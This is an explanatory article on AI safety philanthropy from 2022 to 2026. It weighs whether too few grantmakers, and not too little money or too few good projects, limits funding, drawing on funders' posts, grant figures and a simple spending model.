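# Does a shortage of grantmakers limit the growth of AI safety organizations? What funders have said, 2022 to 2026

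## Who funds AI safety organizations and what grantmakers do

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, including human extinction. Some of it is done at AI companies and universities, and much of the rest at independent nonprofits such as research groups, policy institutes and training programs. Most of these nonprofits have little to sell, so they depend on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a handful of philanthropic funders. Grantmakers are the people who find, investigate and recommend grants on a funder's behalf. Funders and applicants have argued since at least 2019 about whether there are too few grantmakers.

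### The funders

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started in 2014 and became legally independent in 2017, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*. Good Ventures is still its main funder. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety.

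The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Temporary evaluators rank projects, and an algorithm then divides the funders' money according to the rankings, a procedure SFF calls the S-Process. In SFF's list of grants for 2026, Moskovitz appears alongside Tallinn as a funder of many projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly on AI risk, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It raised its money from individual donors and other funders, with no single rich backer. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), a grant report and appeal for donations, put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 income at about 45%.

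A fourth funder, the FTX Future Fund, lasted nine months. It opened in February 2022 as part of the philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Howcroft (2023), in the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, used archived copies of the fund's website to show that it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that it would probably not be able to honour its commitments.

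Some grantees never received money they were counting on. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge expecting a $158,000 grant. He couldn't find other funding by his college's deadline and left on 1 February 2023. Other grantees had been paid but feared they would have to return the money, because US bankruptcy law can allow payments made in the 90 days before a filing to be recovered. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, though none he had spoken to had received a formal demand for repayment.

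The bigger loss for AI safety was probably the giving that would have come next. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to AI-related organizations, but that total is misleading because $500 million of it went to one company, Anthropic. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) estimates from the fund's grants that about $32 million went to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. That is still a lot for half a year, since by its count Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The collapse also broke up a working team of grantmakers.

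### How a grant gets made

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the funder usually initiates a grant. An investigator notices a person or organization, arranges a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea deserves a closer look, the investigator typically spends one to three months examining what the applicant would do, how they would use grants of different sizes, why the work would matter and what might go wrong. Applicants should expect to spend about 20 hours on the process. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

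The investigator then writes up the full case, and a manager and senior leadership decide on it, often within a week or two. More than 99.5% of grants given this "conditional approval" have gone through. The remaining steps are legal and administrative. Coefficient Giving generally recommends the grant to Good Ventures or to another partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own checks and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for a US nonprofit, 40 for a nonprofit abroad and 76 for a foreign university.

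Some grants skip steps. Applicants who answer an open call have already written a proposal, which may go straight to the approval stage. Certain senior staff can also commit small pools of money without the standard approval.

So most of the waiting happens during the investigation, which is skilled work. Investigators also commonly check in with grantees every six months, and when a grant is about to run out, they investigate an eligible grantee again, sometimes more quickly, before any renewal. A funder that keeps adding grantees therefore needs more staff time each year to look after the ones it already has.

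People in the field distinguish two ways of finding projects to fund. In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker evaluates proposals and renewals that applicants bring in. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what project is missing, looks for someone to lead it and offers them the money. A request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on topics the funder names, falls somewhere between the two because the funder chooses the subject and the applicants supply the projects. Coefficient Giving says that its staff identify most grantees directly, but this doesn't necessarily make the work active, since an investigator can find a grantee by phoning a well-known institute about its budget, without starting a new project.

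### McAleese's overview

McAleese published his overview in July 2023 and updated it in January 2025. His method was to add up the grants in the funders' public databases. He counted only work aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, which leaves out research on fairness, privacy or jobs, and he subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF so as not to count the same money twice. The yearly figures jump around, because a grant paid out over five years can land in the total for one. They also leave out small funds, many individual donors and the AI companies' own safety teams. (He estimated the last of these separately, at about $32 million a year.)

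| Funder | Median AI safety grant | AI safety spending in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | about $46 million |
| SFF | $100,000 | about $30 million |
| LTFF | $25,000 | about $4.3 million |

The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites McAleese's figure of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024. The LTFF had planned to spend $8.4 million that year across all its causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, though it defines the field differently.

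The medians remain more accurate, at least as a guide to which applicants each funder served. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, the fund's argument for its own existence, said that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were mostly in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, so small applicants had to look elsewhere. That is a little overstated, because half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were below $257,000 and it had a program for individuals changing careers. But its average grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, so most of its money must have gone to a small number of large grants.

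McAleese also addressed the old argument about whether AI safety is short of talent or money. He proposed asking whether the field would gain more from one additional talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. The salary would be more valuable if good candidates were plentiful and money scarce, because it would quickly be used to hire someone. If money were plentiful and candidates scarce, the person would be more valuable, because the extra money would go unspent.

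He didn't think the test gave a clear answer. Talent can be scarce because nobody has paid for training programs, and funding can be scarce because donors see no promising projects. He suggested leadership as a third possible constraint. The summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, drew 460 applicants and took about 60. There was no lack of interested people, and the round cost less than $1 million, so he doubted that money was the obstacle. People who could act as mentors or build a similar program seemed scarce to him. He concluded that talent, funding and leadership all constrain the field to some extent, and that more of any one would help bring in the others.

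Grantmaking staff are not on his list, but his test assumes they are available. Before $100,000 can "quickly" pay for another researcher, someone at a funder has to find that researcher or read their application, then judge the case and argue for it to a superior. If that person is busy for months, the money goes unspent even though candidates exist, and anyone applying the test will wrongly conclude that talent is scarce.

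### The vetting argument of 2019

Much of AI safety philanthropy comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In March 2019 Toon Alfrink, writing as "EA person", posted *EA is vetting-constrained* on the movement's online forum. He argued that the movement had billions of dollars, a surplus of capable people looking for work and perhaps 10 to 20 new organizations that could bring the two together. He saw two possible reasons why this wasn't happening. Grantmakers might be holding new projects to a very high standard, or they might have too few staff to check every project in time and so fund established organizations instead. He suspected a mixture of both.

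His evidence was a few anecdotes, and he asked readers to prove him wrong. In one anecdote, a startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

Some grantmakers who replied only half agreed. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that support the movement itself, had received fewer applications than she had time for. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink was pointing in roughly the right direction, but that vetting was too narrow a word. The easy grants had gone, she wrote, and the ones that remained took more effort each: the team was inexperienced and needed advice, or the idea was vague and needed sharpening before anyone could be comfortable funding it. Another commenter located the real scarcity in senior people with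 domain expertise and good judgement, whom the funders have to consult, and expected extra staff at the funders to help less than one might hope. (Someone else doubted this, pointing out that venture capitalists get by without being leading experts in the fields they invest in.)

### A simple model

A crude model helps distinguish these claims. In it, a funder's yearly spending is the smallest of three amounts: the money it has, the dollar total of the grants its staff can investigate, and the dollar total of the proposals that meet its funding bar (the minimum expected value per dollar it will accept).

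Suppose a funder has $40 million, $60 million of good proposals, and three investigators who can each handle $10 million of grants a year. Its staff can handle only $30 million of grants that year, so it spends $30 million. A fourth investigator would raise spending to $40 million. A fifth would add nothing unless a new donor provided more money. If there were only $25 million of good proposals, the funder would spend $25 million, and neither a new donor nor a fourth investigator evaluating incoming proposals would change that.

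Outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder rejected proposals because they were weak, because it lacked the money, or because no one examined them properly. According to McAleese's figures, the LTFF accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another, and the FTX Future Fund accepted about 4%, but these rates don't show why the other proposals were rejected.

The staff limit is also less fixed than the model implies. An investigator can move $10 million with about six grants of Open Philanthropy's average size, or with 400 of the LTFF's median size. Judging by Coefficient Giving's timings, large grants take a few months longer to investigate, which is far too little to offset that difference. A funder that is short of staff therefore has a reason to favour large grants over, for example, a request for $80,000 from two people who want to start something. And if the commenter who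 worried about senior people was right, a fourth investigator adds less than the third did, because more write-ups end up waiting for the same few senior people.

The three amounts also affect one another. A funder that expects to run short of money can raise its bar, which leaves fewer "good" proposals even though none has gotten worse. Active grantmaking can increase the supply. If the earlier funder with three investigators receives only $20 million of good proposals, two investigators can handle them. If the third spends the year finding leaders for projects that don't exist yet, and $5 million worth of those projects turn out to be good, spending rises to $25 million. In that case, another grantmaker is useful even though the funder seems to lack projects to fund.

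## 2022 to 2024: one fund short of money, another short of staff

In mid-2023 people in AI safety began to say that money had become scarce. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that grantmakers had complained to him for years about a lack of promising people and projects, but that within a month or two they had begun to complain about a lack of money instead. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, but the LTFF soon published figures that showed a shortage. The LTFF was also short of evaluators. Open Philanthropy had far more money, but only one person there worked mainly on technical research grants.

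### The LTFF's appeal

On 29 August 2023, the LTFF and a sister fund for effective altruism projects, the EAIF, asked the public for money in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch is Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, and calebp is Caleb Parikh, who was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which runs both funds.

Linch (2023) estimated that the LTFF could usefully spend about $1 million a month, or $6.2 million over six months including $200,000 for operating costs. If past trends held, individual donors would give $700,000 in that time. Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 donated, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave the fund $4.1 million short.

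Closing the gap would take another $2 million from donors. Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5 million, and the expected donations would already use $1.4 million of that. The remaining $2.1 million would match the next $1.05 million of donations, and the last $950,000 would get no match. (At the start of August EA Funds had estimated that an extra $1.27 million would be enough. But it had applied the match to every dollar, which would have taken Open Philanthropy about $500,000 over its cap.)

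Linch and Parikh attributed much of the fall in donations to the FTX collapse, which had also left other organizations with funding gaps. They suspected that a bad year for tech stocks and crypto had contributed. The fund had also paid out more than it received in 2022, about $12 million against $7.4 million.

The match was a change from the fixed grants Open Philanthropy had previously given the LTFF, and both sides now wanted more distance between them. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Parikh had met fund managers who thought they should defer to Open Philanthropy's views more than he believed necessary. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, said the match would give more weight to the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the fund and liked it. It also addressed donors' old worry that each dollar they gave might lead Open Philanthropy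 to give a dollar less.

Zabel added that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in the same part of Open Philanthropy's portfolio. So a $1 donation brought the LTFF $3 but may have added only $1 to the field, unless Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to spend the other $2 that year.

Two fund managers described the work that was going unfunded. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, rated the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applicants had just finished SERI MATS and needed money soon to continue their research. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at ARC Evals, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had reviewed, far more than the budget allowed.

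Estimates of how much the LTFF could use varied. Habryka was unsure about the value of funding beyond roughly $2 million. The $6.2 million target also depended on the funding bar, which the LTFF had raised twice since November 2022, the second time because it feared running out of cash. Linch's figure of $1 million a month included projects that would have met the bar before the second increase.

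Commenters also discussed how urgent the need was. Parikh guessed, without much confidence, that $100 now was worth as much to the funds as $140 in three months. One commenter found this implausible and asked why, if it were true, the funds wouldn't give researchers three months' money at a time and pay the rest when the larger donors arrived. Linch replied that people on three-month grants would spend much of the time looking for other jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. The commenter still preferred funding 14 researchers on awkward terms to paying 10 upfront.

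The appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch no longer considered it "very funding constrained", though it could still use more. On 21 December he announced that donors had used up the whole match, which implies that the fund raised about $5.25 million in total, most of its original target.

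### Too few hours to evaluate applications

Bergal published her reflections on stepping down as chair the same year. In 2020, the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Fund managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. Five managers working those hours all year would have had roughly one to three hours per application, including time to discuss difficult cases.

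The fund became slower to reply to applicants. The median wait was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal accepted much of the blame. She had replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open. This brought in proposals other funders never saw, but it also left part-time staff with hundreds of separate deadlines to track. She said the fund had gone from a lively discussion group to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

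Linch and Parikh planned to double the number of managers. That wouldn't have doubled capacity straight away, because Bergal had found that the newer the manager, the more of the chair's time each application took. Technical researchers generally preferred to do research, and Bergal said she was a poor recruiter because she wasn't convinced they should do grantmaking instead. EA Funds listed other obstacles to recruiting, including a shortage of people with any grantmaking experience and of time for experienced grantmakers to manage newcomers.

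The lack of money made the lack of staff worse. Linch called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the fund needed good applications, good grantmakers and money all at once. A strong candidate for chair would hesitate to join a fund that might have little to give away, and good applicants would eventually stop applying to it.

The LTFF expected $2.1 million for the six months from September 2023 and saw about $6 million of good proposals. Its evaluators had been handling about $4.5 million per half-year, going by Bergal's figures, or $6 million at their 2022 pace. So in August, money was the tightest of the model's three limits. By December the fund had raised about as much as its evaluators had shown they could handle, and further donations would have helped less unless the evaluators also gave more time.

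### One person for technical grants

In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, responded to the talk of tight funding. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund many projects, including some new organizations. But someone who read this and tried to start an organization wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money from Open Philanthropy. All three teams whose work touched on AI (technical research, governance, and "capacity building", which funds training and career changes) had too few people to evaluate every plausible grant.

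Her own team had the worst shortage, since she was its only member. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months working full-time on applicants, mostly academics, who had lost FTX funding. Renewals and referrals from existing advisers then took up much of her time. She wanted to keep the rest for hiring and for working out which research mattered most, so she held off on open calls for proposals, because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. One colleague was due to join in October, and she expected to need several months to build up the team.

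Cotra also held grants for founding an organization to a "different and higher bar" than grants to the same person for a career change or a PhD. In Open Philanthropy's experience, grants for new organizations often led to complications that other grants didn't, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced.

This is partly a judgement about the projects. If new organizations really do go wrong more often, even a well-staffed funder should turn down many of them. But limited staff time also contributed. Cotra was very uncertain about how to treat new research organizations, and senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy. Each case therefore needed long deliberation, which made her more reluctant to start. With more staff, Open Philanthropy could have worked out whether its bar was right. It might then have lowered the bar, or kept it and rejected proposals faster.

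By around 2020, Open Philanthropy had a team of three on this work, plus half of Bergal's time, but all three left for other roles in 2021. For part of this period, Bergal handled its smaller technical grants while also chairing the LTFF, so the same person was a bottleneck at both funders.

### The 2023 hiring round

In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs on AI, biosecurity and related risks. Cotra wrote that she had recommended around $25 million in technical grants so far that year, about as much as Open Philanthropy had in all of 2022. She thought that with more staff the figure "could pretty readily double or more". She wanted her team to know the most promising people in the field and seriously consider most plausible applicants, but it was far from doing this.

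According to a footnote to her estimate, the $25 million was considerably more than Open Philanthropy had given annually in the previous several years, when it had more staff on technical safety. So headcount alone doesn't determine spending.

Staff answered public questions about the hiring in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023). Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, said its members were constantly turning down opportunities because they had no time for them. He had put off hiring for years because his strategy kept changing and he didn't want to recruit people into jobs that might disappear. He called the delay a mistake and wished he had begun hiring by 2021.

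Open Philanthropy's hiring also contributed to the shortage. Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building, said that in his past rounds the team often would have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates. He suspected that its standards had been somewhat too high. With almost three weeks left to apply, 53 people had applied for the technical jobs and about twice as many for the governance jobs. Open Philanthropy couldn't match the pay at AI companies, and even some nonprofits paid technical researchers more, so it moderately raised the salaries it offered for associate roles in technical safety.

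Spending did double. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put technical safety commitments at roughly $50 million for 2024. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, still thought this was too slow, and he gave two main reasons. The first was that qualified senior people had been hard to hire, and a search for an experienced outsider to run the technical program had failed. The second was that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants and hadn't noticed quickly enough that better AI models were making such research more useful. More investigators might have noticed sooner, but hiring them would have had a limited effect if the leadership doubted the value of the research they recommended.

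### How many good projects were there?

Peter Favaloro took over the technical portfolio in late 2024. Before his team opened its first call for applications, he agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmaking capacity had limited technical grants too much over the previous year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added that his colleagues had looked for the opportunities they were missing and were somewhat surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found.

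The second half of his statement weakens the case for hiring more evaluators, but less than it first appears to, because a funder can be short of both "shovel-ready" projects and staff. The term excludes the vague plans and inexperienced teams that Zabel had described in 2019, and helping those projects along takes a grantmaker's time. The search may also have missed some ready projects. Cotra had warned a year earlier that her team barely covered its field, and founders with no connection to Open Philanthropy had little reason to write a proposal before there was a call for one.

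There was a similar argument over conservative AI policy groups in the US. In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such groups, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that met his bar. One critic replied that his team didn't know most of the people who could do the work. Both could be right, since his team could only consider candidates it had heard of.

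### The gaps at the end of 2024

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a list of AI safety organizations that could use more money. He had just served as an evaluator for SFF. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding, but it had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, and some other organizations couldn't easily take its money. Think tanks outside the US, for example, didn't want to appear to be under American influence. He guessed that the affected groups had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round.

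SFF planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round but gave more than $19 million. It also published a list of organizations that would have received more if it had another $5 million or $10 million to give. Todd warned that the evaluators had put less effort into deciding where this extra money would go. But they had already found and ranked the projects, so SFF's tightest limit was money.

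Open Philanthropy is harder to classify as short of money or short of staff. In the model, a funder's money is a single sum, but Good Ventures had stopped funding some categories of work, and hiring more investigators at Open Philanthropy would not have made its money available to organizations in them. For work that Good Ventures would fund, Todd thought staff time was still a constraint. He expected Open Philanthropy to miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent.

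Most of the names on his list were established groups that wanted to grow. He suggested giving $1 million to the biosecurity group SecureBio, which had received $250,000 from SFF, and funding more places on MATS (formerly SERI MATS). In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine lightly fictionalized examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They ranged from $6,000 to $175,000, and nearly all were for individuals or small teams to do research. One was for an organization, an existing community group in Southeast Asia. So neither list is good evidence that promising new organizations were waiting for money.

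For those, Todd proposed "angel donors", smaller donors who would find a new organization, pay for its start and then pass it on to Open Philanthropy to fund its growth. One reader sold $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he had planned, to donate quickly. Early money could spare a founder the first wait, but Open Philanthropy's staff would still need time to investigate the organization when it asked for a larger grant.

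## 2025 to mid-2026: larger budgets and the dispute over hiring grantmakers

Cotra ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety team alone in 2023. By 2025 the team had more people and an open call for proposals. Its grants before and after these changes are the closest thing to a test of whether hiring grantmakers gets more good projects funded.

### The team that tripled

Jake Mendel (2025) reported in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Mendel, who had joined about a year earlier, added that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding nearly everything good, the extra $100 million would have gone to weaker projects and lowered the average. A steady average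 suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because nobody had found or examined them.

But other things changed in the same year. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that a detailed RFP had helped raise technical safety grants from $46 million to $157 million, and that a new approval process for it had let the team move faster. His figures are a little higher than Mendel's for both years. The team also had a much larger budget. And better AI models were making safety research more useful, as Berger had noted a year earlier, so there were probably more good projects to fund.

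The RFP's effect on spending depended on staffing, since the team needed people to write it and read the replies. A colleague commented on Mendel's post that his sections of the RFP on theory and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) had drawn better proposals than the colleague could have. Without Mendel, the team would have made fewer grants in both areas. The quicker approvals and the better models, however, could have raised spending without new staff.

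The claim about impact is also the team's own judgement, made in a post written to recruit more grantmakers, and many of the grants were less than a year old. Even after growing, the team had only three grant investigators. Mendel's account is good evidence that a few more people can give out much more money, but much weaker evidence that the extra money did as much good as the rest.

In Mendel's main example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing power to run an experiment. Mendel talked to him a few times, encouraged him to plan something bigger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something ambitious in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They founded Theorem, which got into the startup accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort.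 According to Mendel, both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim that high without the grant.

A busy grantmaker would probably have simply approved or declined the $10,000 request. But Mendel chose this example from among the team's grants, so it may not be typical, and a high valuation mostly shows that investors expect to make money. It is harder to tell whether Theorem will make AI safer, and Mendel described himself as only "reasonably excited" about the approach.

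### How many grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years as a grantmaker. In March he estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. When he included program leaders, advisers and people in related jobs, the total rose to perhaps 70 to 90.

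Hazell also wrote that he had regularly seen proposals that plausibly met the bar get rejected or delayed too long, mostly because there weren't enough grantmakers to evaluate them properly. This is more direct evidence of a shortage than the headcount is, but he gave no numbers, and some of those proposals might have failed a proper evaluation.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed published work on hiring in the field and also concluded that there were too few grantmakers. The review's section on grantmakers draws mainly on Hazell and Mendel, as Zurek acknowledges, so it adds little independent support. Zurek also reported that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. He guessed that funders might not be able to grow much faster than that without losing quality.

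The summer 2026 funder digest gives staff numbers and expected AI safety grants, which we can use to estimate expected grants per staff member. Besides the funders already introduced, the table includes Macroscopic Ventures (a Swiss nonprofit) and the OpenAI Foundation (which owns a large stake in OpenAI).

| Funder | AI safety staff | Expected grants in 2026 | Grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
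| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1 billion | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $350 million | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250 million | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| SFF | 8 | $30 million | $3.8 million |

These are best guesses from public information, and Longview's total assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Dividing Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 by the same 70 people gives under $6 million per person, but that compares last year's grants with this year's larger staff.

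The 70 people at Coefficient Giving alone exceed Hazell's estimate for the whole world, probably because he counted only those who investigate and recommend grants, while the digest seems to count everyone at the funder who works on AI safety. Of the four technical team members listed as mentors in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a training placement for junior grantmakers, two are program officers, one is chief of staff and one works in operations. If half of the 70 investigate grants, each would be responsible for about $29 million a year.

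Even the $1 billion is uncertain. Muehlhauser described it as the AI grants that Good Ventures alone would make in 2026. But in *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving's job description for the hiring round he was promoting, about $1 billion covers both AI and biosecurity (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). If the job description is correct, the AI total and the amount per person are both lower.

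### Muehlhauser's case for hiring

Coefficient Giving opened that hiring round in spring 2026, with at least ten jobs across five teams, and said its biggest bottleneck was people rather than funding. On 13 May, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), writing as lukeprog, argued this at greater length in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

He said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people could vet projects for them or create new ones. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". He added that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the job often stayed empty,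 because the organization routinely hired fewer people than it planned to in each round.

Muehlhauser said his team funded incoming proposals, renewed and expanded earlier grants, and created new grantees through active grantmaking, which took far more staff time per dollar than the other two. The team was nevertheless doing more active grantmaking, because it now expected very powerful AI sooner and many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. To free up staff time, it had closed an RFP that he would have preferred to keep open.

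The shortage is therefore partly due to the kind of work the team chooses. If the team only wanted to spend its budget, it could put everyone on proposals and renewals. Berger had described the same choice in Coefficient Giving's letter in March. He wrote that new grantees required far more labour at first but could absorb more money later, and warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 as a result.

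The $30 million also overstates what one more hire adds. Colleagues would have handled some of those grants anyway, especially the renewals, and Muehlhauser himself says the rest would be delayed by a year. That delay is serious if very powerful AI is only a few years away, but much less so if it is 20 years away.

### Why do well-known organizations still need money?

The most popular reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who named five organizations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why any unspent money shouldn't go to them.

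He had sometimes served as one of SFF's temporary evaluators, who spend a month or two investigating applicants and then direct millions of dollars, often on the common-sense judgment that an organization seems good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that a group his colleagues rated highly might still have a gap for any of four reasons:

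- It wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and other money was scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the funding bar.
- It had become able to use more money since its last grant, and staff couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It was in the queue for a renewal or expansion, and nobody would get to it soon.

Only the last two come from a lack of staff. More grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wouldn't help an organization that wanted a different funder or one that fell below the funding bar. Another commenter pointed out that almost all of the five had received Coefficient Giving money, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as much as Alexander had in mind.

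Muehlhauser said he was happy to fund many of SFF's grantees generously. He knew things that made him doubt some of its other grants, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. He also expected his team's new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, did little beyond responding to applications.

That answers half of Alexander's argument. SFF can do useful work on established groups even if it can't design a new organization and find someone to run it. But for a known grantee stuck in the queue, a quick check by a temporary evaluator looks like a cheap solution, and Muehlhauser didn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't use one. One reader suggested that he at least tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant.

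### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage. He extrapolated older estimates to about 1,400 people working on AI safety and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten staff, each grantmaker is responsible for fewer than three organizations. Many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grants, and many grants are renewals, so he thought the actual load was even lighter.

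A Coefficient Giving grantmaker posting as "cb" answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio wasn't very informative. cb said a better ratio would count the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. cb added that grantmakers who handle renewals also comment on plans, help with key hires and encourage grantees to expand.

Abramovitch was not convinced. He wrote that almost anyone might work on AI safety if paid to, so the alternative ratio has no natural limit. He added that if money was plentiful while good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

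The ratio of twenty-eight workers per grantmaker doesn't show whether a shortage of grantmakers limits growth, because it counts only people whom grantmakers already support. There could be a long queue of good proposals or none at all. But Abramovitch's last point is a real challenge to active grantmaking, since someone who can spot a gap and plan an organization to fill it might do more good by running that organization.

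### Over 1,500 applications

Other commenters asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser said that it sometimes did, but often ended a hiring round with too few candidates above its bar. It kept the bar high partly because managers' time was also scarce. One commenter suggested hiring more managers.

Mendel had addressed the same question in November, when his team wanted three or four more grantmakers. He expected to lower the hiring bar slightly but feared "diffuse long-term negative effects" from lowering it a lot, and admitted that this might be the wrong trade-off. Hazell added that a manager can check a researcher's work before it is shared, but a grantmaker's bad decision has worse consequences and is harder for a busy manager to catch.

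Whether the high bar makes sense depends on how much grantmaking the team loses when a weaker hire takes up a manager's time. Suppose the hire moves $30 million in grants that are half as valuable as usual, equivalent to $15 million in normal grants, and takes up a fifth of a manager's time. If the manager would otherwise move $100 million, the team loses $20 million in grants to gain the equivalent of $15 million. If the manager would otherwise move $50 million, the team loses only $10 million for the same gain. Muehlhauser gave no figures of this kind, so readers couldn't tell which case was closer to his team's.

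Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline by a week, to 24 May, because, Muehlhauser said, it had received too few applications. On 25 June a commenter posted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500 applications, and took this as proof that the bottleneck was imaginary.

It isn't proof, because 1,500 applications can contain very few suitable people. According to the email, the applicants who stood out had prior exposure to AI safety or biosecurity, proposed good projects and did well on a short written assignment. But the general appeals for applicants misled some readers about their chances. Alexander said he no longer passed them on to friends who seemed suitable, because so many capable people applied without success. He had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Both Hazell and Muehlhauser replied that they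 didn't, and Muehlhauser named four colleagues the team had hired during or soon after their studies. A reader noted in September that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Experienced people were scarcer, which limited how many juniors the team could hire.

Many people who could do the work don't want the job. Mendel wrote that his team looked for people who could succeed in research, and that most of them would rather stay in research. When he got his own offer, he was the only candidate left. The 2026 jobs paid starting salaries of about $152,000 to $320,000, depending on level and location. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

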